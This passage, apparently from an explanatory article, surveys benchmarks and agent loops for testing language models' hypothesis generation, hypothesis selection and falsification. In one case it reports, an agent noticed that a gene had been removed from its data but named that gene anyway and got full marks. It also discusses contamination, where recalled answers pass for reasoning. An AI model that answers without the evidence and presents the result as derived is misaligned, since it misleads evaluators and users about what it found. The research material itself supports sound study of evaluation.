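The elliptic-curve seeds and the disputed enzymes are single cases, so they cannot show how often a model proposes a good hypothesis. Researchers estimate this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. The rule is much harder to write for abduction than for arithmetic, because several hypotheses may fit the same observations, while a sum has one right answer.

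Silver, lead and mercury(I) would all explain the white precipitate, so a benchmark whose answer key lists only mercury(I) gives no marks to a model that proposes silver, even though silver was well worth testing. A multiple-choice question can avoid this by offering silver and sodium, since only silver would explain the precipitate. But the model then doesn't have to think of silver itself, so the question cannot measure generative abduction.

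### Generation and selection

Researchers have called both kinds of task "abductive reasoning", which may be why one earlier review ranked abduction as the easiest kind of reasoning for language models while another assessment found that models struggle with it. In an April 2026 survey, Salimi and colleagues propose a two-stage definition much like Lipton's. Hypothesis generation produces a set of candidate explanations {h₁, …, hₙ} for an observation, by recalling a familiar pattern or inventing something new. Hypothesis selection compares the candidates and picks the best, h\*, by criteria such as simplicity, coherence and predictive power.

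Under this definition, a task counts as abductive if it tests either generating hypotheses or selecting among them. Generation is roughly abduction in Peirce's sense and selection in Harman's, so a model's "abduction" score means little unless we know which stage the task tested.

Salimi and colleagues then tested eleven models on nine datasets. The models ranged from Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The table gives the best result any model achieved, in per cent.

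| Dataset | Task | Selecting | Generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Explain what connects two everyday events | 87.2 (people 91.4) | 94.0 valid answers |
| e-CARE | Explain an everyday cause and effect | 88.0 (people 92.0) | 95.6 valid answers |
| DDXPlus | Diagnose a patient | 98.7 within three guesses | 63.0 within three guesses |
| True Detective | Solve a long mystery story | 42.9 (people 47.0) | Not tested |
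| MuSR | Identify a murderer | 68.0 (people 92.1) | Not tested |
| UNcommonsense | Explain an unlikely outcome | Not tested | 84.0 preferred to a human-written explanation |
| ProofWriter | Supply a missing premise | Not tested | 21.5 |
| AbductionRules | Supply a missing premise | Not tested | 99.6 |
| NeuLR | Supply a missing premise | Not tested | 70.8 |

DDXPlus allows the cleanest comparison between the stages because the measure is nearly the same for both. GPT-5.4 placed the right disease among its top three in 98.7 per cent of cases when it ranked a given list of diagnoses, but in only 63.0 per cent when it had to name the diseases itself.

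ART's results seem to point the other way, but its two scores measure different things. An explanation counted as valid if it had the right form and addressed the task, which is an easy standard to meet. When a judge compared explanations directly, it preferred GPT-5.4's to the human-written one 71.3 per cent of the time. The same model scored only 3.84 out of 100 on BLEU, which counts the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text, so a good explanation in different words scores close to zero.

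ProofWriter has a similar problem. The model has to add a fact that makes a given conclusion provable. Salimi and colleagues suspect that several facts would often work, but an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the answer key. GPT-5.4 scores 21.5 per cent on exact match and 61.6 per cent on a measure that gives partial credit.

### How much harder is generation?

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, November 2026), a larger follow-up, tested eight newer models on 27 datasets. Averaged over models and prompts, accuracy on ART was 84.5 per cent when the models chose an explanation and 38.2 per cent when they wrote one. On e-CARE, the figures were 82.8 and 47.5 per cent.

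Guessing accounts for part of the drop, because these questions offer two options. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/2 on average. A score of 84.5 per cent then corresponds to knowing 69 per cent of the answers, still far above 38.2 per cent.

The scoring accounts for another part of the gap between proposing and choosing explanations, though nobody has measured how much. A language model judged each written explanation against a single reference, so it may have marked good alternatives wrong. The true gap is therefore probably smaller than the gap in raw scores.

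Jev, a commercial decision system, provides better evidence that the two abilities differ. It picks an option from a list and cannot write an explanation, yet it scored 88.0 per cent on e-CARE, where only two of the sixteen language-model results were higher, and 86.7 per cent on ART. A system can therefore do very well on these selection tasks without being able to generate a hypothesis. Jev did much worse on True Detective, where clues are scattered through a long story. It scored 36.0 per cent, while the best language model scored 73.3 per cent. The language model's score is also well above the 42.9 per cent in the survey a few months earlier, although the new test used only 50 stories and different prompts.

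Asking models to write out their reasoning usually helped when they could derive the explanation step by step from given premises, but it often hurt performance on open-ended tasks. On one open-ended scientific task, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 76.7 to 64.7 per cent.

Comparisons between abduction and deduction have the same scoring problem. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models generally did worse on abductive tasks than on deductive ones. Salimi and colleagues pooled published results for their survey and found a median accuracy of about 80 per cent for deduction and 42.5 per cent for abduction. But abductive problems often have several right answers, whereas deductive problems usually have one, so an answer key that accepts only one answer would lower the abductive scores even if models were equally good at both.

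### IBE-Eval: scoring the virtues of an explanation

Philosophers who defend inference to the best explanation say that good explanations are simple and coherent. *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (Dalal, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure such qualities automatically. Its method, IBE-Eval, uses two-choice questions about everyday causes and effects. A language model writes an explanation for each answer as a chain of if-then steps. IBE-Eval scores both explanations on four criteria and selects the answer whose explanation scores higher.

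- Consistency is whether the conclusion follows from the steps. GPT-3.5 translates the explanation into Prolog, a programming language for logic, and a solver looks for a proof.
- Parsimony has two measures, the number of rules in the proof and the number of nouns in the explanation that were not in the question or answer.
- Coherence is how strongly each "if" supports its "then", as rated by a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another and averaged over the steps.
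- Uncertainty is the amount of hedging, such as "probably" or "might be", which a further model estimates.

Suppose a car would not start, and the possible causes are a flat battery and a recent wash. The first explanation might be that the flat battery left the starter without power, so the starter could not turn the engine. The second might be that washing the car let water into the ignition, which prevented a spark, so the engine could not run. Both explanations are consistent, but the second needs an extra step, so parsimony favours the battery.

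Consistency alone picked the right answer 51 to 55 per cent of the time, about as often as chance, because the models could construct a valid argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Using all four criteria raised accuracy to between 70 and 77 per cent, depending on the model and dataset. GPT-3.5 acting as a judge was right 43 to 63 per cent of the time, and people at least 90 per cent. IBE-Eval's scores also correlated better with human judgement than the GPT-3.5 judge's did (0.64 against 0.31), though the human judges were the researchers themselves.

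Hedging was the strongest predictor of a wrong answer. Unlike simplicity, which is a property of the explanation, hedging may only reflect the model's low confidence in the answer it has to defend. IBE-Eval may therefore partly measure the confidence the model already had. It also cannot detect a false premise directly, and it still depends on an answer key, because Dalal and colleagues used questions with known answers to set the weight of each criterion.

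IBE-Eval measures inference to the best explanation. The model writes the supporting arguments, but the question supplies both hypotheses. In later methods, the model proposes the hypotheses itself, and they are judged more by what they predict than by their wording.

### GEAR: scoring a set without an answer key

*GEAR* (General Evaluation for Abductive Reasoning; He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adopts Peirce's idea of abduction as generating hypotheses and rejects the search for a single best explanation. It uses puzzles in which a hidden rule turns inputs into outputs, such as one list of numbers into another, so that a computer can run each hypothesis as a program.

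1. The model sees up to four input-output pairs and writes a program that would produce those outputs.
2. It then sees its earlier programs and has to write a different one. This continues until it has produced three bad hypotheses. A hypothesis is bad if the program is unusable, if it contradicts an observation, or if at least 80 per cent of its predictions repeat those of earlier hypotheses.
3. Consistency requires a hypothesis f to reproduce every observation, so that f(inᵢ) = outᵢ for each pair i.
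4. Generalizability is the share of a prepared set of inputs, S, for which the hypothesis gives a definite output. If P(f) is the set of input-output pairs that f predicts on S, generalizability is |P(f)| / |S|, where the bars mean the number of members.
5. Diversity is how much the consistent hypotheses disagree about S. It has two measures, γ and β.

The measure γ is the average number of different predictions for each input:

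γ = |P(f₁) ∪ P(f₂) ∪ … ∪ P(fₘ)| / |S|.

The measure β compares the hypotheses in pairs. The distance between two of them is

d(f, g) = 1 − |P(f) ∩ P(g)| / |P(f) ∪ P(g)|,

which is 0 if they make identical predictions and 1 if they share none. β is the average distance over all pairs.

For example, suppose the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all gave the output 1. "Copy the input" fails the consistency test because it would output 10 for the input 10 instead of 1. Four other hypotheses pass, and the table shows what they predict if S consists of 0, 2 and 12.

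| Hypothesis | 0 | 2 | 12 | Generalizability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the digits | 0 | 2 | 21 | 1 |
| Divide the number by itself | Undefined | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Always answer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Look up the answer in a list of the three known pairs | None | None | None | 0 |

The lookup list fits the data perfectly but predicts nothing new. The other three hypotheses make six different predictions across three inputs, so γ is 2. Reversing the digits shares no predictions with either of the others, so its distance from each is 1. "Divide the number by itself" and "always answer 1" share two of three predictions, so their distance is 1/3. β is the average of 1, 1 and 1/3, or about 0.78.

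The scores depend on the choice of S. If S had not included 0, dividing the number by itself would have scored as high on generalizability as always answering 1.

He et al. ran nine models, including OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini, on 1,500 problems and collected 50,340 hypotheses. Only 17,835 were consistent with the observations; 28,159 contradicted an observation the model had just seen, and 4,346 were unusable. o1 and o4-mini produced the most consistent hypotheses. Larger models did not reliably produce more diverse hypotheses. All nine models are old by late 2026, so the method now matters more than the scores.

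They also measured how many plausible hypotheses would have been marked wrong under an answer key. They took hypotheses that fitted the visible observations and tested them against hidden observations from the same puzzle, as a conventional benchmark would. About 80 per cent of equally plausible hypotheses would have counted as wrong.

Penalizing a hypothesis for failing on a new observation may be unfair if abduction means proposing hypotheses rather than accepting them. Such a hypothesis is false and should not be accepted, but if it fit everything seen so far, proposing it may still have been good abduction. GEAR tries to score only how well a model proposes hypotheses.

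GEAR's weakness is that it does not measure whether a hypothesis explains anything. The rule "always answer 1, except that 12 gives 7" fits the observations and makes a prediction for every input. Only two thirds of its predictions repeat earlier ones, so it counts as new and raises γ from 2 to 7/3. Few people would think this exception worth testing. Still, higher GEAR scores went with a better chance of passing the hidden tests in most settings, though the advantage shrank as the number of hidden observations grew.

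Its scores are easier to defend as a measure of the variety of a model's hypotheses than as a measure of abduction as a whole. The task resembles abduction in that the model must produce the hypotheses itself, and each hypothesis makes the observations expected. But the observations need not surprise the model, and a rule for transforming numbers is closer to a generalisation than to a cause.

### HypoSpace: listing every hypothesis that fits

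*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of the candidate set a model misses, which diversity does not show. Its problems are small enough for a computer to list every hypothesis that fits the data. In one kind of problem, the model is told which parts of a system change when each part is disturbed in turn, and must propose causal networks that would produce those effects. The benchmark records the share of proposals that fit the data (validity), the share that are not repeats (uniqueness), and the share of the complete list that the model finds (recovery).

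When the list of possible causal networks was small, the best models found nearly all of them. With 160 possible networks and 160 attempts, every network that GPT-5 proposed was valid, but it found only 71.2 per cent of the 160. Picking at random from the complete list 160 times, with repeats allowed, would find about 63 per cent on average. GPT-5 therefore covered the list only slightly better than random picking, even though it could see its earlier proposals.

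A short calculation shows why asking again may not help. Suppose a model has K favourite hypotheses, which together take up a share α of its draws. After N independent draws, the expected number of different hypotheses is at most

K + N(1 − α).

If the same ten hypotheses make up 99 per cent of the draws, 160 draws will yield at most 11.6 different hypotheses on average. In a harder task about interactions between genes, allowing three times as many attempts did not reliably improve recovery. The models also tended to propose simple hypotheses. In one comparison, none of the seven models found any valid hypothesis with more than three logical operators. Asking for hypotheses of a specified complexity helped four of them find some, but lowered GPT-5's overall recovery by 7.7 percentage points.

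HypoSpace makes the bad-lot problem measurable: every hypothesis a model proposes can fit the evidence while the true one is missing. It tests how well models generate hypotheses, but not how they choose among them. Its lists of possible hypotheses are complete only because the problems are small and artificial, and Chen and colleagues do not present it as a test of real scientific discovery.

### Elenchos: noticing a change and explaining it

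None of these methods requires the observation to be surprising. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, July 2026) introduces Elenchos, a test that comes closer to Peirce's schema. The test starts from a formal system such as the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which every operation is a function applied to something. An agent compares this system with a second version whose rules may differ. It has to decide whether they do and, if so, infer which ones.

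Subtraction can illustrate the task, although this example is not from the paper. In the usual system, 9 − 3 − 2 equals 4. If the second system gives 8, one hypothesis is that it groups the numbers from the right, as 9 − (3 − 2). Another is that it treats every minus sign after the first as a plus, as in 9 − 3 + 2. Both would give 8, so noticing the difference does not identify its cause. The expression 9 − 3 − 2 − 1 would distinguish them, because the first hypothesis predicts 7 and the second predicts 9.

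Steiglechner and colleagues tested frontier and mid-tier models and found that they were consistently better at detecting that a system had changed than at identifying the altered rule responsible. The models performed substantially worse when several altered rules interacted, and then often found only some of them. Larger reasoning budgets brought only modest improvements, though Steiglechner and colleagues treat that finding as preliminary.

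Detecting a change supplies the surprising fact in the first line of Peirce's schema. Attributing the change requires the hypothesis that would make that fact a matter of course, so the attribution score bears on generative abduction. A benchmark that reported only whether models noticed a change would miss their weakness at attribution. Elenchos also has a known answer, the rule that the program altered. Marking other answers wrong is fair only if no other alteration would produce the same behaviour.

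### Recall of training data

A model can also score well because its training text included the problem and the answer. Researchers call this contamination. Developers disclose only part of their training data, so outsiders usually cannot check directly whether a model has seen a particular benchmark.

Recall undermines a test of abduction when it replaces the step from the observation to the hypothesis, as when a model recognises a patient's case from a published dataset and repeats the diagnosis printed with it. Remembering facts is not a problem in itself, since a doctor who diagnoses a rare disease has to remember that it exists.

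Older benchmarks are the most exposed to memorization. One of the datasets behind IBE-Eval dates from 2012, and ART from 2020, so both were available long before developers trained the current models. A model that remembers the answer earns full marks on a multiple-choice question, and also on a written question scored against a single reference. Scoring against a single reference is misleading in a second way, because a model that works out a different good explanation may fail. IBE-Eval offers only partial protection, because a model that remembers the right answer may hedge less when defending it. *AbductionBench* uses new prompts, but it also draws on existing datasets.

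GEAR is harder to pass by recall alone. Its puzzles are public, so a model might remember the intended rule, but that is only one hypothesis and the test requires more. In HypoSpace, a program can generate new problems on demand, and a model would need to remember a whole list of solutions for each. It could still succeed by following a systematic search procedure learned in training. That would be more like DENDRAL's generator than a flash of insight, but it would be a real way of producing hypotheses.

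In Elenchos, recall partly hinders the model. Knowing the ordinary rules of the lambda calculus helps it notice that a result is wrong, but does not show which alteration caused the result and may bias it towards the familiar answer. Some of the gap between detection and attribution could therefore reflect what models remember rather than how well they form hypotheses. Repeating the test with a newly invented reference system would help to separate the two, because a model would have to learn both the normal and the altered behaviour from the examples given.

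## Whether agents look for evidence against their own hypotheses

In GEAR and HypoSpace, the researchers supply the observations and the model explains them. In a hypothesis loop, the agent also decides what to observe next, so it can choose tests that its hypothesis will pass. For example, the silver hypothesis about the white precipitate was false but would have passed the hot-water test. An agent that keeps choosing such tests builds up a long record of successes for a false hypothesis, even though every result is genuine.

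### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason studied this problem in people in 1960. He showed participants the numbers 2-4-6, told them the numbers followed a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other three-number sequences. An experimenter said whether each one fit the rule. The rule was that the numbers increase.

Suppose a player suspects the rule is "even numbers rising by two" when it is actually any three rising numbers. The player tries 6-8-10 and then 20-22-24, and gets a yes both times. Every sequence that fits the player's hypothesis will get a yes, because it also fits the actual rule. The player becomes more confident and never learns that the rule is broader. Trying 1-2-3 would expose the mistake at once, since the hypothesis predicts a no and the experimenter would say yes.

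*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that only 6 of Wason's 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule, though 21 eventually found it. Those who were right the first time averaged 1.79 tests that violated their current hypothesis for every test that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others. Psychologists call the tendency to look for supporting evidence confirmation bias.

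A test that fits the hypothesis can still refute it if the hypothesis is broader than the rule, as Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. Suppose the player suspects "any rising numbers" and the rule is "even numbers rising by two". The player tries 1-5-9, expects a yes and gets a no. The player would have learned nothing from trying 9-5-1, which fits neither the hypothesis nor the rule.

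*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) sets out which tests can refute a hypothesis in different situations. A positive test fits the player's hypothesis, and a negative test does not.

| The hypothesis is | Hypothesis | Rule | Tests that can refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower than the rule | Even numbers rising by two | Rising numbers | Negative only, such as 1-2-3 |
| Broader than the rule | Rising numbers | Even numbers rising by two | Positive only, such as 1-5-9 |
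| Partly overlapping with the rule | Even numbers | Rising numbers | Positive, such as 6-4-2, or negative, such as 1-2-3 |
| The same as the rule | Rising numbers | Rising numbers | None |

A player who doesn't know the rule can't tell which row applies, so it is safest to try both kinds of test. People given Wason's example, 2-4-6, tend to end up in the first row because the example has several striking features that the rule doesn't require.

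### Hidden categories in FALSIFYBENCH

The 2-4-6 task is very probably in language models' training data, so Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the numbers with categories of things. In one game, the player is given "relay", "primary coil" and "solenoid". These are all electrical devices, but the hidden rule is the much broader category "artifact". On each turn, the player either guesses the rule or names three more items to test, stating its current hypothesis and its reason for choosing them. A second copy of the same model, which is given the rule, answers whether all three items fit. The game ends after 20 turns.

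Because the examples come from a narrow category, players usually begin with a hypothesis that is too narrow, and only a negative test can refute it. Twelve models each played 100 games. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, solving 75 per cent, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 41 per cent, the most of any model without extended reasoning. About 73 per cent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were negative, compared with 18 to 34 per cent for the models without extended reasoning. The smallest models did poorly even with extended reasoning, and GPT-5-Nano solved only 12 per cent.

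Models that ran more negative tests generally solved more games, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The pattern also held within individual models. For example, positive tests made up 20 per cent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests in the games it solved and 50 per cent in those it failed. Wrong answers from the second copy of the model did not explain the failures.

These correlations do not show that negative tests are better in general, because the games were designed to reward them. Games that began with overly broad hypotheses would have rewarded positive tests instead. Some of the difference within each model may also reflect reverse causation, since a player that has run out of good ideas may start testing badly.

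GPT-5.2-Chat's failed game with the electrical parts shows that good tests may not be enough. By the model's fourth turn, the answers it had received showed that gears, springs and pulleys fit the rule and that happiness, freedom and velocity do not. It guessed "tangible physical objects", which was wrong. It then turned to properties of the words themselves, such as whether they had two syllables or contained the letter "o". It justified one guess by stating that "chair", "car" and "computer" all contain an "o", which is true only of "computer". "Man-made objects" would have fitted every answer the model received, but the closest it came was "man-made components of engineered systems".

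Nine of its fourteen tests in that game were negative, so it did look for evidence against its hypotheses, but it lacked the right hypothesis. This seems to be common among the stronger models. GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one rule about the spelling, sound or form of the words in 92 per cent of the games it failed.

### Why the label "inductive" matters

Bertolazzi and colleagues describe their benchmark as a test of inductive reasoning. The player does generalise from examples, but in Peirce's terms the game also requires abduction. In a game that GPT-5.2-Chat won, its hypothesis was that the rule concerned sensory organs, and it tested heart, kidney and lung to see whether other organs would fit. This test is induction. They did fit, which was surprising if the rule concerned the senses. The model then used abduction to propose "anatomical body parts", a rule under which the result would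 be expected.

Calling the task a test of abductive reasoning affects how people interpret a low score. A failing model may have tested its hypotheses well but never thought of the right one, or it may have had good hypotheses but tested only examples that fit them. The turn-by-turn records show which happened.

### Changing how models choose tests

Jhaveri and colleagues also used sets of three numbers, with new hidden rules and up to 45 tests per game. They compared eleven models, counting the same model with and without extended reasoning as two. All eleven made fewer negative tests than positive ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding 73 per cent of the rules, with 0.66 negative tests for each positive one.

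Extended reasoning helped models find the rule but did not make them more likely to test against their hypotheses. When the researchers switched it on for Qwen3-32B, the success rate rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but the number of negative tests per positive test fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Perhaps the extra reasoning helped the model think of better rules, so it succeeded more often despite choosing less informative tests.

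The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. One was to pick a property of the last set of numbers and propose a set with the opposite property. The other was to find two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. Among the six models with extended reasoning, these instructions raised average success from 42 to 56 per cent and increased the share of negative tests. This is stronger evidence that the choice of tests affects success than a correlation would be, although thinking about opposites may also suggest new hypotheses. Models without extended reasoning benefited much less consistently.

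The habit also carried over to another task. The researchers trained Qwen models on games the models had played under the first instruction, then gave them the Blicket test, in which a player works out which objects switch on a machine. The trained models did better than the originals, though not as well as models that received the instruction during the test.

Number games are far removed from research, but *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports related behaviour in agents that write their own search queries and choose which results to open. In one comparison, an agent that started with a wrong answer and one that started with no answer both opened the evidence against that answer but reached different conclusions. Agents could also be less likely to change strategy after a history of unproductive searches than after a neutral history of the same length.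 An agent therefore has to act on contrary evidence as well as find it.

### What a test is worth

Whether a test is positive or negative is a rough guide to its value. A better measure is expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956. It is the amount by which a test will reduce uncertainty on average, calculated before anyone runs the test. For a test t with possible results r,

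EIG(t) = H − Σᵣ Pr(r) × Hᵣ.

Here H is the current uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, and Hᵣ is the uncertainty that would remain after result r. Both are entropies measured in bits, with H = −Σₕ Pr(h) log₂ Pr(h). One bit is the uncertainty between two equally probable hypotheses.

The earlier probabilities for the white precipitate were 0.5 for silver, 0.3 for lead and 0.2 for mercury(I), which gives an uncertainty of about 1.49 bits. Hot water has a 0.3 chance of dissolving the solid, which would leave lead as the only candidate. It has a 0.7 chance of leaving the solid unchanged, in which case silver would have a probability of about 0.71 and mercury(I) about 0.29, and 0.86 bits of uncertainty would remain. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.86, or about 0.60 bits, so the test removes about 0.88 bits on average. Ammonia gives a different result for each metal, so it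 removes all 1.49 bits.

| Test | Average uncertainty left (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Add acid to a second sample | 1.49 | 0 |
| Hot water | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Ammonia | 0 | 1.49 |

The acid provides no information because all three candidates predict another white solid. By the same formula, if "even numbers rising by two" and "any rising numbers" are the only candidates in Wason's task and are equally probable, testing 6-8-10 provides zero bits and testing 1-2-3 provides one.

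However, the calculation is seriously limited because it considers only the hypotheses on the list. If the player has thought only of "even numbers rising by two", every possible test is worth zero bits, including the one that would refute it. Similarly, if the list in the chemistry example leaves out mercury(I), hot water and ammonia are worth 0.95 bits each, although only ammonia could reveal that a candidate is missing.

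It also requires a probability for every result under every hypothesis. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) uses information gain to justify its diagnostic agent's questions, but the working system scores the questions' coverage instead, because it has no model of the likely answers.

Choosing experiments by expected information gain reduces the number needed when a model can predict results reasonably well. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), an agent starts with a hypothesis and 16 possible experiments and picks one at a time. This method took roughly 30 to 40 per cent fewer experiments than random choice to reach the same degree of belief in the right conclusion, but it was only slightly better than asking Claude Opus 5 to choose. A current model can therefore pick informative tests fairly well when it is given the hypothesis and the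 list of experiments.

### Experiments that separate hypotheses

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that also has to produce the hypotheses. It looks for hidden laws in simulated systems and divides the work among two language models and several conventional programs.

1. A small model writes candidate laws in batches of five. A program groups them by mathematical form and stops asking when new batches barely change the mix, or after 20 candidates.
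2. A larger model reads these groups, proposes a leading hypothesis and some rivals, and suggests conditions under which their predictions might differ.
3. A program calculates what each candidate predicts under those conditions and favours experiments where the predictions disagree most.
4. The simulator returns the results, and a program fits the candidates to all the data so far. It also refits the favourite to random resamples of the data. If the predictions stay stable, later experiments refine the favourite instead of separating it from its rivals.

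For candidates f₁ to f_K, the disagreement about an experiment x is the standard deviation of their predictions on a logarithmic scale:

Δ(x) = Std(log₁₀ f₁(x), …, log₁₀ f_K(x)).

*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why this is useful. A drug slows an enzyme, either by competing with the molecule the enzyme acts on or by attaching elsewhere on the enzyme. Let s be the concentration of that molecule, in units of the concentration at which the enzyme works at half its maximum speed without the drug. For a suitable dose of the drug, the textbook equations give rates, as fractions of the maximum, of s/(2 + s) if the drug competes and s/(2 + 2s) if it attaches elsewhere. At s = 0.01, both rates are about 0.005 and Δ is only 0.001. At s = 100, the rates are 0.98 and 0.50, and Δ is 0.15. The experiment worth running therefore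 uses a high concentration of the molecule.

Kabra and colleagues tested the loop on NewtonBench, an existing set of altered physical laws, and on their own benchmark, ActiveSciBench, which has 57 problems about enzyme reactions and 45 about networks of genes that switch one another on or off. The agent can run only a limited number of experiments and must also work out which variables matter. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each method recovered the correct form of the law or the exact network.

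| Problems | LLM-AutoSciLab | Best method using fixed data | Best rival that chose experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical laws | 67.6 | 24.1 | 24.5 |
| Enzyme reactions | 35.1 | 7.9 | 31.6 |
| Gene networks | 31.1 | 6.7 | 4.4 |

The gain over fixed data is large, but choosing experiments accounts for only part of it, because the fixed-data methods also lacked a language model's hypotheses. Kabra and colleagues partly separated the two effects by removing the disagreement-based choice of experiments from their own system, and its performance fell substantially on all three sets of problems.

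The hypotheses matter too. On the enzyme problems, LLM-AutoSciLab's closest rival also chose experiments where its candidates disagreed, but took those candidates from a fixed library written by people. It recovered 77.8 per cent of the easy laws, more than LLM-AutoSciLab's 55.6 per cent, but none of the hard ones, where LLM-AutoSciLab recovered 42.9 per cent. Good tests were enough when the library contained the true mechanism, but harder problems needed candidates from outside it.

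The system's scores may be inflated because its memory can include a candidate's error against the true law partway through a run, and the system may keep a candidate as its final answer because that error is low. A scientist investigating an unknown law could not measure this error. The main experiments also used simulators without noise, which are much easier to work with than a laboratory.

Yuh and colleagues' own system replaces the disagreement score with expected information gain, calculated over both the form of each law and its unknown constants. When every system used Claude Opus 5.5, it made more accurate final predictions than LLM-AutoSciLab and the other agents on four benchmarks, including the enzyme problems. It can also add laws to an incomplete list. After each experiment, a program shows the language model where the current equations fit badly. If a straight line leaves errors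 that follow a curve, for example, the model can propose a curved law. This is a new abduction, with the bad fit as the surprising fact to be explained.

### Loops built on Peirce's three stages

*IDEA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early loop with separate steps for abduction, deduction and induction. The agent proposes a hypothesis, plans how to test or use it, and revises it based on the results. The paper tests the agent on RULEARN, which has 300 puzzles with hidden rules. In one type of puzzle, a reactor combines strings of letters, so that AB and C might give ACB. The agent has to work out the rule and then use it to make a target string.

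GPT-4o solved 50.3 per cent of the puzzles with the three-stage loop and 43.3 per cent with ReAct, which does not require an explicit hypothesis. People solved 63.3 per cent of the subset they attempted. Across the models, the loop also reduced repeated actions by 30.2 per cent. Repeating an action in these puzzles wastes a turn because it always gives the same result.

Graduate students then assessed the stages separately on half the puzzles. GPT-4o's first hypothesis was right about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for people, who often didn't state one when they were unsure. But fewer than 20 per cent of the models' revisions improved the hypothesis, compared with 40 per cent of people's. He et al. count revision as induction, but it also includes thinking of a better hypothesis, so the low figure could also reflect weak abduction.

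In *Boldly Propose, Carefully Verify*, a workshop paper from May 2026, Sabaté, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use the language model only to propose hypotheses and design tests, and leave planning to a conventional search program. Their agent plays Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player must learn what rules such as "WALL IS STOP" do. The program predicts the result of each move and calls the model only when the prediction fails, so the scaffold detects the surprising fact that starts abduction in Peirce's account. Over six levels, three of the model's rule descriptions were wrong, and the agent corrected two of them immediately. The trial was small, and a person did the planning on the last two levels because the search had become too slow.

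Current models still have difficulty inferring hidden rules. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on puzzles in which the player draws a path across a grid without knowing what makes a path valid. The game rejects an invalid path and highlights the squares that broke a rule. Each private game has 20 levels, and failing one ends the run. Claude Fable 5 cleared the most levels, 24 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra cleared almost as many.

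Ning and colleagues told some models the rules to find out how much of the difficulty lay in discovering them. On the first five levels of the public games, Opus 5 then solved every level, and its score for solving them efficiently rose from 59.9 to 97.8, so its main difficulty was finding the rules. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B rose only from 8.0 to 10.1, so it struggled even when it knew the rules. We can't tell from the scores whether Opus 5 failed to think of the right rule or failed to draw the paths that would have revealed it.

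## What agents' working shows about testing and revision

A right answer does not show how an agent reached it. An agent that names mercury(I) as the source of the white precipitate may have tested for it, remembered the exercise from its training text, or guessed.

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) deleted the gene PECAM1 from a dataset, then asked an agent which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but answered PECAM1 anyway because it was "the only option left", and it received full marks on the benchmark. On 18 questions about gene activity in single cells, agents built on Claude models were right 95 per cent of the time with the data and 83 per cent without any data.

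The rule-guessing games showed that wrong answers are ambiguous too, so some researchers have turned to agents' traces, where tests and revisions should be visible. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), for example, reports task success separately from inquiry behaviour, basing the latter on 10,926 labelled steps.

### From a trace to a graph

Ríos-García and colleagues studied agents in eight scientific domains, including the simulated laboratory for identifying ions. Four mainly involve carrying out a known procedure: simulating molecules, building model surfaces for catalysis, training a program to predict the properties of materials, and operating an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface with a fine probe. A fifth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, takes more strategy. In the other three, agents must form hypotheses about something hidden: the ions in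 a solution, the structure of a molecule, or the layout of an electrical circuit.

More than 25,000 runs combined three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b) with two scaffolds, ReAct and structured tool calling. In structured tool calling, the model requests tools in a fixed format and does not have to explain what it is doing.

The agents did well on guided procedures but poorly on problems with hidden structure. With ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the ions in 60 per cent of runs at the easiest level and 28 per cent at the hardest, while GPT-4o identified them in 6 per cent at the easiest level and none at the hardest. Success was also hard to repeat, as the probability that all independent attempts would succeed fell below 5 per cent by the fourth to sixth attempt for ions and molecular structures.

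To see how the agents worked, Ríos-García and colleagues turned about 620 of the ReAct traces into graphs. In a first pass, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements (interpretations of a result) or commitments (settling on an answer that the evidence does not yet fully support). In a second pass, it drew arrows between steps that depend on one another. The researchers count updates as a sixth kind of step, but in the labelling instructions an update is an arrow from an old hypothesis to its replacement.

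One of these graphs comes from a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to identify a molecule from its NMR spectrum, whose signals show how many hydrogen atoms occupy each kind of position.

1. Hypothesis. The molecule is a particular isopropyl ester.
2. Test. The agent simulates the spectrum that this ester would give.
3. Evidence. An arrow leads from the test to its result. The simulated spectrum has a signal from six hydrogens where the measured spectrum has one from only three.
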